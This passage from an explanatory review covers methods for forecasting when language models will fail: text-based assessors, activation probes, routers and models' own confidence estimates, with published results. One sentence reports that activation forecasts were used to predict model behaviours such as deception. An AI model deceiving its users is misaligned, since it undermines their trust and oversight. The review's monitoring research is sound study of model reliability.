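The second step allows the most choice. The simplest approach counts the short sequences of words or characters in the question. A more common approach uses an embedding, a list of numbers that another neural network computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An analyst can also choose features by hand, such as the question's length or whether it contains digits.

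For the third step, logistic regression adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Suppose there are only two features, the number of reasoning steps a question needs and whether it is about law, and the fitted total is 3 − 0.8 × steps, minus a further 1.2 if the question is about law. A two-step question on another subject has a total of 1.4, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts to an 80% chance of success. A four-step legal question has a total of −1.4, or a 20% chance. A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees, each of which sorts questions by a series of yes-or-no tests. This makes it more flexible, so it can represent a rule such as "long questions are hard only if they are about law".

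When the data come from several systems, the fourth step must keep all the results for a question together, either in the training set or in the test set. Otherwise the assessor could be trained on one model's result and tested on another's for the same question, and the first is strong evidence of the second.

### Early assessors for language models

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built an assessor for data wrangling, which means converting dates, names, email addresses and similar entries into a standard format. They tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 Google models. Each prompt contained zero to ten worked examples, followed by one entry to convert. They described each piece of text by 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether it began with a digit or contained an @ sign, and trained the assessor, a random forest, on about 194,000 results.

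The assessor predicted GPT-3's results on unseen questions with an AUROC of 0.916, only slightly below the 0.929 of GPT-3's own token probabilities. Each forecast took about 1,450 simple comparisons, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a model with billions of parameters. Rejecting every query with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 5,114 failures (46% of the total) and lost 226 correct answers (less than 2%).

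However, those 226 answers were 4% of the rejected queries, and the assessor had given each rejected query less than a 1% chance of success. Its lowest forecasts were too low, even though its ranking was very good. The task was also unusually easy to forecast, because GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on how many worked examples the prompt contained. An assessor could separate many successes from failures from that number alone.

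An assessor of this kind needs many marked answers from each model it covers, and developers often have to change models when a provider retires the old version. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to reduce this work by training one assessor on the results of many earlier models. The assessor receives an embedding of the question and a record of which questions in a small reference set the model got right and wrong. To forecast for a new model, an analyst only has to run that model on the reference set. If the model gets the arithmetic questions right and the legal ones wrong, the assessor can draw on how earlier models with similar records did on the question at hand.

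On questions like those in training, this shared assessor did about as well as assessors trained on a single model's full set of results. Picking the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods the researchers tried. On unfamiliar kinds of question, all the assessors did considerably worse and no method was clearly best.

### PredictaBoard: a test of 492 pairs

Assessors predicted failures much less well in PredictaBoard, the benchmark that supplied the Winkler skill score described earlier, than they did on data wrangling. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. They turned the questions into numbers in four ways, ranging from counts of word sequences to OpenAI embeddings, and fitted three classifiers to each. This gave 12 assessors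 per model and 492 model-assessor pairs in all.

Most pairs did only slightly better or worse than a forecaster who ignores the question. The best had an AUROC near 0.7 and a skill score near 0.15. None of the four ways of representing the text was consistently best. The researchers also fine-tuned small language models as assessors, but these performed worse than the simpler classifiers.

The assessors' usefulness varied more between models than the overall result suggests. High AUROCs occurred only for accurate models. For the weakest models, every assessor had a skill score below zero, and the richest text representation made the score worse, which suggests that the classifiers had fitted noise in the training data. Some of these models probably guessed at many questions, and a question's text can't be used to predict which guesses will be right. For the most accurate models, the richest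 representation gave the best forecasts, so their failures followed some pattern that could be detected from the text.

With the best pairs, a user who can tolerate 20% errors could keep a good share of the questions. This is a modest result, because the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply at a tolerance of 10%, was small at 5%, and was close to zero for every pair at stricter limits. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so users with different tolerances may need different pairs.

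The researchers looked at the most extreme mistakes of one of the best pairs, in which the assessor used logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings to forecast the success of a version of GPT-4o. The questions the assessor wrongly expected GPT-4o to answer correctly were mostly short and seemed straightforward. Those it wrongly expected GPT-4o to fail were very long, and many were about law or engineering. One, which it gave a 35% chance of a correct answer, asked whether an appeal court would overturn the conviction of a shop owner who had carried cash into Canada without reporting it. The forecasts were reasonable, since a person who saw only the questions might well have made the same mistakes.

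To test transfer, the researchers applied the assessors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 questions that test various kinds of reasoning. They could do this for 38 of the models, but not for GPT-4o. All the measures got worse, especially calibration. The best pairs also differed from those on MMLU-Pro, so a user could not have used the MMLU-Pro results to pick the best assessor for BIG-Bench Hard.

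### Rating what each question demands

A question's text may reveal little about its difficulty until someone works out what answering it would take. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore replaced text embeddings with ratings of what each question demands. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that affect difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Nature* under the same title, with many further tests in a supplement.

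In a classic test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. The volume rubric covers exercises that combine many small tasks. Ten additions need no more arithmetical ability than one, but a model that gets each one right 98% of the time will get all ten right only 82% of the time. The last rubric, atypicality, rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The researchers also recorded how hard each answer is to guess, making 19 numbers per question.

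GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is full agreement. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a random forest to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared this approach with a random forest that used the average of each question's GloVe word embeddings, an older way of representing text, and with a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B that read the question itself.

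They tested all three assessors in three ways. In the easiest test, the new questions came from the same tasks as the training questions. In the second, they came from tasks withheld from training, and in the third, they came from withheld benchmarks. The table gives AUROC, with expected calibration error in brackets, averaged over the 15 models and weighted by their accuracy.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
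|---|---|---|---|
| 19 rated demands | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did, but they were better calibrated. Their advantage grew on new tasks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the improvement there is much clearer in calibration than in AUROC. This matters to users because they have no past results on a new kind of task to correct the probabilities with.

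GPT-4o was the most predictable model, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks contained too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models begin to fail.

These AUROCs are well above PredictaBoard's, but the two studies are hard to compare because PredictaBoard's main test used one benchmark with a single format, while the general-scales study pooled 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. An assessor can score well on such a mixture by identifying which benchmark a question comes from and predicting the model's usual success rate on it. The same problem arose in Roulston's weather study, which pooled places that were easy and hard to forecast. A user whose questions all belong to one task should expect a lower AUROC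 than the table shows.

### Why ratings might transfer better than text

An embedding mostly reflects a text's topic and phrasing. If the mathematics questions in an assessor's training set came from difficult competitions, the assessor may learn to associate mathematical vocabulary with failure. On a new benchmark with easy mathematics and difficult history, that rule would rank the questions in the wrong order. Something like this may have happened to the GloVe assessor, whose AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.40, worse than chance, on new benchmarks.

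Ratings put questions from different subjects on the same scales. A legal puzzle and a scheduling problem may share no vocabulary, but if both rate 4 for logical reasoning, the assessor can apply what it learned from one to the other. This works only if the training questions cover the relevant combinations of demands. Some benchmarks, including one on chemistry, had combinations that hardly overlapped with those in the other benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think such gaps explain much of the assessor's drop in performance on new benchmarks.

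The next table gives average AUROCs from the supplement for several simpler sets of inputs. These help show how much the detail of the ratings contributes.

| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most informative | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
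| One rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All 19, with Llama-3.1-8B as the rater | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

For the fourth row, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty. Predictions based on this single rating were almost as good on new benchmarks, where they slightly outperformed the fine-tuned Llama model's. The 18 rubrics did better, but by only about 0.05. Much of what transfers therefore seems to be general difficulty, which a capable language model can estimate without any rubric.

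The last row gives a fairer comparison with the fine-tuned assessor, because GPT-4o is a far stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B and its ratings draw on knowledge that the fine-tuned assessor lacked. When an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B did the rating instead, the AUROC on new tasks fell to 0.76, below the fine-tuned model's 0.79. On new benchmarks the ratings were still slightly ahead, at 0.71 against 0.69. Their calibration errors also remained much lower, at 0.03 and 0.04 against 0.08 and 0.12. The ratings' advantage in ranking therefore comes partly from using a stronger rater, but they are better calibrated even with the weaker one.

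GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the 15 models when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions in its place. Its AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.876 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings and 0.882 with its own, so its role as rater does not seem to explain why it was the most predictable.

Ratings have two drawbacks for everyday use. A language model has to rate each new query before the assessor can make a forecast, which takes some of the time and money the assessor is meant to save. Two wordings of the same question will also usually get the same ratings, so an assessor that uses ratings alone usually can't predict that the assessed model will answer one correctly and the other wrongly.

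### When the assessed model changes

The most recent models in the general-scales tests were o1 and some small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. PredictaBoard's most accurate model was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. These models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the AUROCs above may not hold for newer models. More accurate models also give an assessor fewer failures to learn from. At 84% accuracy, o1 got about 2,500 of the 16,108 questions wrong, while a model with 98% accuracy would get about 320 wrong.

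An update to the assessed model can make an existing assessor rank questions worse than chance. Suppose a model gets 90% of legal questions and 50% of arithmetic questions right, and a user asks equal numbers of each. An assessor that scores each question by the model's success rate in that subject has an AUROC of 0.74. The provider then releases a version that gets 98% of the arithmetic questions right and still gets 90% of the legal ones right. The old assessor still ranks every legal question above every arithmetic one, so its AUROC falls to 0.32. A user who followed it would have a person check the arithmetic and would trust the legal answers, which now contain most of the errors.

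If an update improves a model by similar amounts on every kind of question, the assessor still ranks questions roughly correctly, but its predicted probabilities of success are too low. A few hundred graded answers from the new version would be enough to check whether the improvement is even and, if it is, to correct the probabilities.

The most thorough remedy is to run the new version on all the training questions and refit the assessor. The general-scales method saves part of this work because its ratings describe the questions, not the model, so they remain valid after an update. Training the random forest on the ratings took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned assessor. Most of the remaining work is running the new model and marking its answers.

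The supplement also describes one assessor for all 15 models, which did about as well as 15 separate ones. It doesn't solve the problem of updates, because it identifies each model only by a label, and a new version's label would not have occurred in training. Pacchiardi and colleagues' shared assessor avoids this by describing each model through its answers to the reference questions. An update then requires marking about a hundred new answers, provided that the new version's successes and failures follow similar patterns to those of earlier models.

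A third approach, also in the supplement, uses no trained classifier. The researchers first estimate the model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. For a new question, they subtract the question's demand from the model's ability on each scale and convert the difference x into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). They then average these probabilities across the scales, together with a term for how easily the answer can be guessed.

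The forecast depends on how the probabilities for each demand are averaged. Suppose a question has only two demands, and the model's ability is three levels above one and three levels below the other, giving probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. Their ordinary average is 0.50, but a model that lacks a necessary ability will usually fail however strong its other abilities are. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, gives a more plausible 0.21. The version that ranked questions best used an average between these two, and had a mean AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11. This was an easier test than forecasting for new benchmarks, because the abilities were measured on the same collection of questions. An analyst would need to measure the abilities again after a model update. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same abilities as the full set.

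Operators can also retrain an assessor continually on recent results, as the NMC did. The NMC could check its forecasts against the actual weather within days, for every region, with no extra work. With a language model, someone has to mark the answers, so 60 days may yield very few results. An operator who discards all results from before an update avoids mixing old and new data, which harmed the NMC's predictions in the summer of 1991, but has to start again with hardly any failures on record.

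## Probes that read a language model's activations

A probe learns from the same kind of marked answers as an assessor that uses only a question's text, but the probe's input is the set of numbers the answering model computes while reading the question. The text alone doesn't show what that model has learned about the subject.

### Training a linear probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, called its activation at that layer. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,560 numbers. A token's activation can draw on all the tokens before it, so the activation at the last token of the prompt can reflect the whole question before the model writes any of its answer.

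To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on a question, stores the activation and lets the model answer. The researcher labels the question 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. After doing this for hundreds or thousands of questions, the researcher fits a logistic regression, as for an assessor, with one weight for each number in the activation. Training the probe doesn't change the model, whereas P(IK) trains the model to predict whether it knows an answer.

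A regression with thousands of weights and perhaps only hundreds of training questions can fit its labels perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, and they use questions held out of training to choose the size of the penalty and the layer to read. Picking the best of many layers inflates the score on those held-out questions too, so the final test needs a third set.

### Probes against simpler predictors

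In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, has low, medium and high reasoning settings. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder competition problems), AMC and AIME (two American school competitions), and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). In most of the mathematics tests, a model was counted as successful if the most common of its five sampled answers was right.

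The probes were compared with two predictors that use only the question's text. One uses the question's length in words, and the other uses counts of its words, with more weight on rare ones. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Test | Probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

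The probe was clearly better than word counts on the two large tests. The AIME comparison means little because the model solved only three of the 30 problems. Word counts came closer to the probe on programming, where they scored 0.86 and the probe scored 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

### Hard for people and hard for the model

The AMC problems have difficulty scores based on how real students did. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict these scores and another to predict each model's own success rate over repeated attempts. They evaluated both sets by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual values put the problems in the same order.

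Across Qwen2.5-Math and GPT-OSS-20B, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Much of human difficulty can be predicted from a problem's wording, since word counts alone reached 0.72 to 0.74. The success rates are also noisier. GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts per problem, so its measured rate can take just six values, and a model that solves most problems has many ties at 100%. The way success is measured therefore accounts for some of the gap, and it also limits how well other failure forecasts can score.

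However, difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for students. At every reasoning setting, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A user who treated long reasoning as a sign of likely failure would therefore partly be measuring how hard the problem is for people.

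### More reasoning, less predictable answers

The most important result is that raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high increased its accuracy on MATH from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. If this holds generally, failures become harder to foresee as models improve by reasoning for longer. However, the accuracies are for MATH alone, while the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. The results for individual benchmarks, which also include AMC, are less uniform.

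| Test | Accuracy, low | Accuracy, high | AUROC, low | AUROC, high | Failures at high (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.6% | 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.855 | 400 |
| AMC | 60.3% | 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.691 | 485 |
| GSM8K | 90.0% | 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.680 | 74 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.375 | 2 |

On MATH, the AUROC did not fall. About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the high setting left only two failures. Each failure is in half of the pairs that the AUROC compares, so the ranking of one problem can change the score greatly, and the size of the average fall depends mostly on these two problems. AMC gives much better evidence of a real loss of predictability, because it has 2,975 test problems. Its AUROC fell at each step, from 0.793 to 0.735 to 0.691.

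One possible reason is that a more accurate model gives the probe fewer failures to learn from. The AMC probe had 640 training problems. If the model failed as often on those as on the test, they included about 250 failures at the low setting and 100 at the high one. MATH had 6,000 training problems, with about 480 failures even at the high setting, which would explain why its AUROC held up. GSM8K fits this explanation less well, since its probe had roughly 270 failures and its AUROC still fell by 0.09.

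The outcome may also depend more on the reasoning itself. A model that writes thousands of tokens has many chances to make or notice a mistake after the probe has made its forecast. Two attempts at the same problem can therefore end differently, which limits how accurate any forecast made from the prompt can be, although taking the most common of five answers removes some of this randomness. Longer reasoning may also solve the problems that looked hard from the start, leaving failures that are harder to distinguish from successes. Training the probes on equal numbers of failures at each setting would help separate these explanations.

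Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still present but in a form that a weighted sum can't capture. As evidence, they report that a non-linear probe, a small neural network, recovered much of the loss at the high setting, with an average AUROC of 0.76. But the network did worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.82 against 0.86) and GSM8K (0.61 against 0.68). The whole recovery came from AIME, where the network's AUROC of 0.86 again rests on two failures. The network also did far worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates on AMC, with a rank correlation of 0.11 against 0.40.

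Long reasoning did not prevent prediction in another family of models. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, using a small network that takes in activations from every layer. Averaged over the same eight tests, the probe's AUROC was about 0.74 to 0.77 for the version that reasons at length and 0.73 to 0.75 for the version that answers more directly. The two versions were trained differently, so the comparison is less direct than testing one model at three settings, but it is evidence against a general rule that long reasoning prevents prediction.

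Non-linearity mattered much more in that study. On the base version of the model, the network averaged 0.789, compared with 0.581 for a linear probe. However, the linear probe averaged forecasts from all layers, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues picked the best layer, which may explain part of the difference.

### Choosing a model for each question

A probe's forecast can also decide which model should answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models. The choices were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three settings. Every option had its own probe, and the router picked the one with the highest value of

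p − λc,

where p is the forecast chance of success, c is the option's usual cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap option has p = 0.85 and c = 0, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ at 0.2, the router picks the cheap one, by 0.85 to 0.75. With λ at 0.05, it picks the expensive one, by 0.90 to 0.85.

| Strategy on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
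| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect forecasts | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. But most of that saving doesn't require a probe, because using the medium setting for every problem costs even less and loses only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Compared with always using the medium setting, the router got about 35 more of the 5,000 problems right for an extra 78 cents. The λ of 0.10 came from a sweep over the test problems, so a user who had to fix it in advance might do slightly worse.

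With λ set to 0, the router ignored cost and was more accurate than any option used alone. This was possible only because the options failed on different questions and the probes partly predicted which ones would fail. On GSM8K, however, the router gained nothing, since always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same 94.5% accuracy for slightly less money.

### Warning signs during the answer

If a model's reasoning partly determines the outcome, watching that reasoning should help a forecaster predict it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) follows a model's uncertainty from token to token. The method uses token probabilities and gradients instead of activations, so it isn't strictly a probe, but it needs the same access to the model as a probe does.

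At each token they computed three quantities:

- the entropy of the probabilities for the next token;
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model picked, which is largest when p is 0.5;
- the squared size of the gradient of p, which measures how much p would change if the model's weights changed slightly.

They also computed versions of all three for the model's final answer, then reduced each series to five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the reasoning, its overall slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression predicted success from the resulting 30 numbers.

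On GSM8K, the AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Uncertainty was generally higher in reasoning that led to wrong answers, and it usually fell less as the reasoning went on. The best AUROC using only the first 300 tokens was 0.801. A forecast this early has to rely on the next-token measures because the final answer is not yet available.

A program could therefore stop a doubtful attempt and start another. It is less clear how much computation this would save, because many GSM8K solutions are only a few hundred tokens long and the 300th token may be near the end. The researchers also excluded attempts that never reached an answer, which a user would count as failures. These made up about 10% of attempts by the two models trained to reason at length. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, the method reached 0.799 for Llama-3.1-8B but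 only 0.519 to 0.672 for the other four models.

### Forecasting the answer's activations

A more ambitious approach is to predict what the model's activations will be while it answers. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained separate networks that take only the activations on the prompt and predict the average activation over all the answer's tokens. It used 500,000 prompts from real conversations, each with four answers sampled from Qwen3.5-9B.

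The best forecast explained 88% of the variation in this average across prompts, and 76% and 72% on two collections not used in training. Some of the networks also predicted how much the four answers would differ, without generating them. For Qwen3.5-9B, the predicted and actual variation had a rank correlation of up to 0.83, although the predictions were about 50% too large. For another model, Gemma 4, the correlation was at most 0.37.

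One model's activations on a prompt could also forecast another model's answers. With 100,000 training prompts, activations from the older Qwen2.5-7B explained 81% of the variation in Qwen3.5-9B's answers, while Qwen3.5-9B's own activations explained 86%.

He and Jiralerspong used the forecasts to predict behaviours such as deception, not wrong answers. For all four groups of behaviour they tested, one of their forecasts predicted the behaviour better than a classifier applied directly to the prompt's activations, though some gains were small. Correctness may be harder to predict, because a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can differ by a single digit, which may barely change an average over hundreds of tokens.

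### New subjects and new versions

Like an assessor, a probe can learn patterns that hold only for its training questions. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-3-4B in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, using nine datasets of medical questions and five of reading comprehension. The table gives average AUROCs.

| What the probe was trained on | Medical | Reading |
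|---|---|---|
| The same collection | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| One other collection of the same kind | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other collections of the same kind | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| The same, using 250 of the 2,560 numbers at random | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| The other kind of task | 0.489 | 0.500 |

A probe trained on one medical collection was not much better than guessing on another, and probes trained on one of the two kinds of task were no better than guessing on the other. Training on several collections recovered the lost performance. Discarding nine-tenths of the activation at random helped further, probably because it made the probe less able to fit quirks of its training questions. Choosing the 250 numbers more carefully raised the best scores to 0.689 and 0.807. Predictions from word counts scored only 0.58 and 0.55 on unfamiliar collections, so the activations contained information beyond the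 wording. The medical figures are rough, because another language model marked the answers and the test sets for three of the collections contained only 8 to 10 errors each.

Compressing a probe's input too far stops it from generalizing to different kinds of questions. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that a few dozen combinations of the activation's numbers were enough for trivia questions like those in training. The probe transferred much less well to questions about more obscure facts when it had fewer than 256 combinations, and it didn't transfer at all with 16.

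How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much better probes did than always guessing the more common outcome. On unfamiliar datasets, a Llama model's probes kept 81% of that advantage, while those for a Gemma and a Qwen model lost all of it. The direction of transfer can matter too. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting, Lugoloobi and colleagues' MATH probe did as well on GSM8K as a probe trained there (both scored 0.69), but the GSM8K probe scored only 0.66 on MATH, where the MATH probe scored 0.86. When a probe fails on new text, the activations may still contain the information, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out, and a newly trained probe might find it.

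Probes held up better when the model was updated, at least within a single training run. Liu and colleagues trained their probe on OLMo-3-7B after 200,000 training steps, then applied it unchanged to the final version. Its AUROC fell only from 0.764 to 0.751. The probe's probabilities were less robust than its ranking of queries. When the researchers damaged a version of the model with random noise, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.760, but the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 29% while the average forecast fell only from 52% to 46%. After an update, an operator would still need some marked answers to correct the probabilities.

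### What a probe needs, and what it can't show

Only someone who can run a model's weights can read its activations. That includes the developer of a closed model and anyone with an open one, but not a customer who receives only text. The published tests described here used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how well probes would work on the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

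Training a probe also requires labeled examples of failures, which become scarce as a model improves. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) proposes altering a copy of the model so that it becomes uncertain about easy questions, training a probe on the copy, and applying the probe to the original model on hard questions. However, the altered copy's activations may differ from the original's in other ways.

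A successful probe shows that information about failure is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The activations also reflect the question's subject, length and difficulty for people, and a probe can predict failures from any of these, much as an assessor does. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention such as steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), whose tests hold question difficulty fixed, reports that steering along directions taken from probes did not improve a model's answers.

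*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared Gemma 3 27B's activations when it was more and less confident in an answer, then steered the model by shifting its activations along the difference. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the model uses something related to confidence when it decides whether to answer, but a failure probe may detect something else. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) trained one probe to predict whether Gemma 4 31B would decline and another to predict whether it was correct. Steering along a direction linked to the model's stated confidence changed how often it declined, but a model can become more willing to answer without becoming more likely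 to be right.

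## Asking a language model for its own chance of success

The simplest failure forecast comes from asking the model itself. This takes no marked answers, no extra samples and no access to activations. A user can ask at three points, with prompts like these:

| Request | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Predict success before answering | "Don't solve this problem yet. If you had one attempt, how likely would you be to get it right, from 0% to 100%?" |
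| State a confidence with the answer | "Choose A, B, C or D, then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your choice is right." |
| Judge a finished answer | "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Sydney. Is this answer (A) true or (B) false?" |

The second prompt adds only a few tokens to the answer. The third can go to a new session or a different model, which can check the work at length before replying.

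It is hard to get an advance prediction from a model that reasons before it replies, because the model may solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before it estimates its chance of success. For this reason, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) switched off hidden reasoning when they tested models on short programming problems in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. Long tasks that require the model to run commands avoid this difficulty because the model can't complete them by reasoning alone.

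### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested early versions of two of these requests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mainly used four models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text.

P(True) measures a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. The model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer again, with a choice between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)" as its next token, whereas verbalised confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes.

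Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding up to 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. This version combines the model's judgement with how much its sampled answers agree. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when evaluating answers from smaller models, which suggests that a better model's mistakes are harder to recognise.

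P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's prediction, made before answering, of the chance that it will answer correctly. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict these labels from the question. The best prediction in this example is 0.67, the fraction of sampled answers that were right.

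The table gives results for the largest model, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks. A question counted as a success if more than half of the model's 30 answers to it were right. This removes much of the luck in single answers, so these AUROCs can be higher than those for forecasts of one attempt.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
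|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia was very good at ranking arithmetic questions by its chance of answering them correctly, but its probabilities were much less accurate than after training on arithmetic. On story completion, it gave almost every question a low chance of success, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. As with assessors, calibration suffered most when the type of question changed.

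P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right (0.463 versus 0.408 for the first model, 0.477 versus 0.409 for the second). The estimates therefore depend partly on the particular model, but a gap of about six percentage points is small for questions on which the two models had opposite results, so general difficulty seems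 to explain most of the forecast.

### How later training can harm calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards accurate probabilities for the next token. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These stages reward a response regardless of the probability the model gave it. If one answer to a question is right 70% of the time and every alternative is right less often, reinforcement learning favours giving that answer every time. This pushes the answer's probability towards 1, while its accuracy stays at 70%.

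Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF version of their model looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected its probabilities on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 without changing the order of the options, so the training had left the ranking information intact. They warned that heavier training might cause distortions that a single temperature can't correct.

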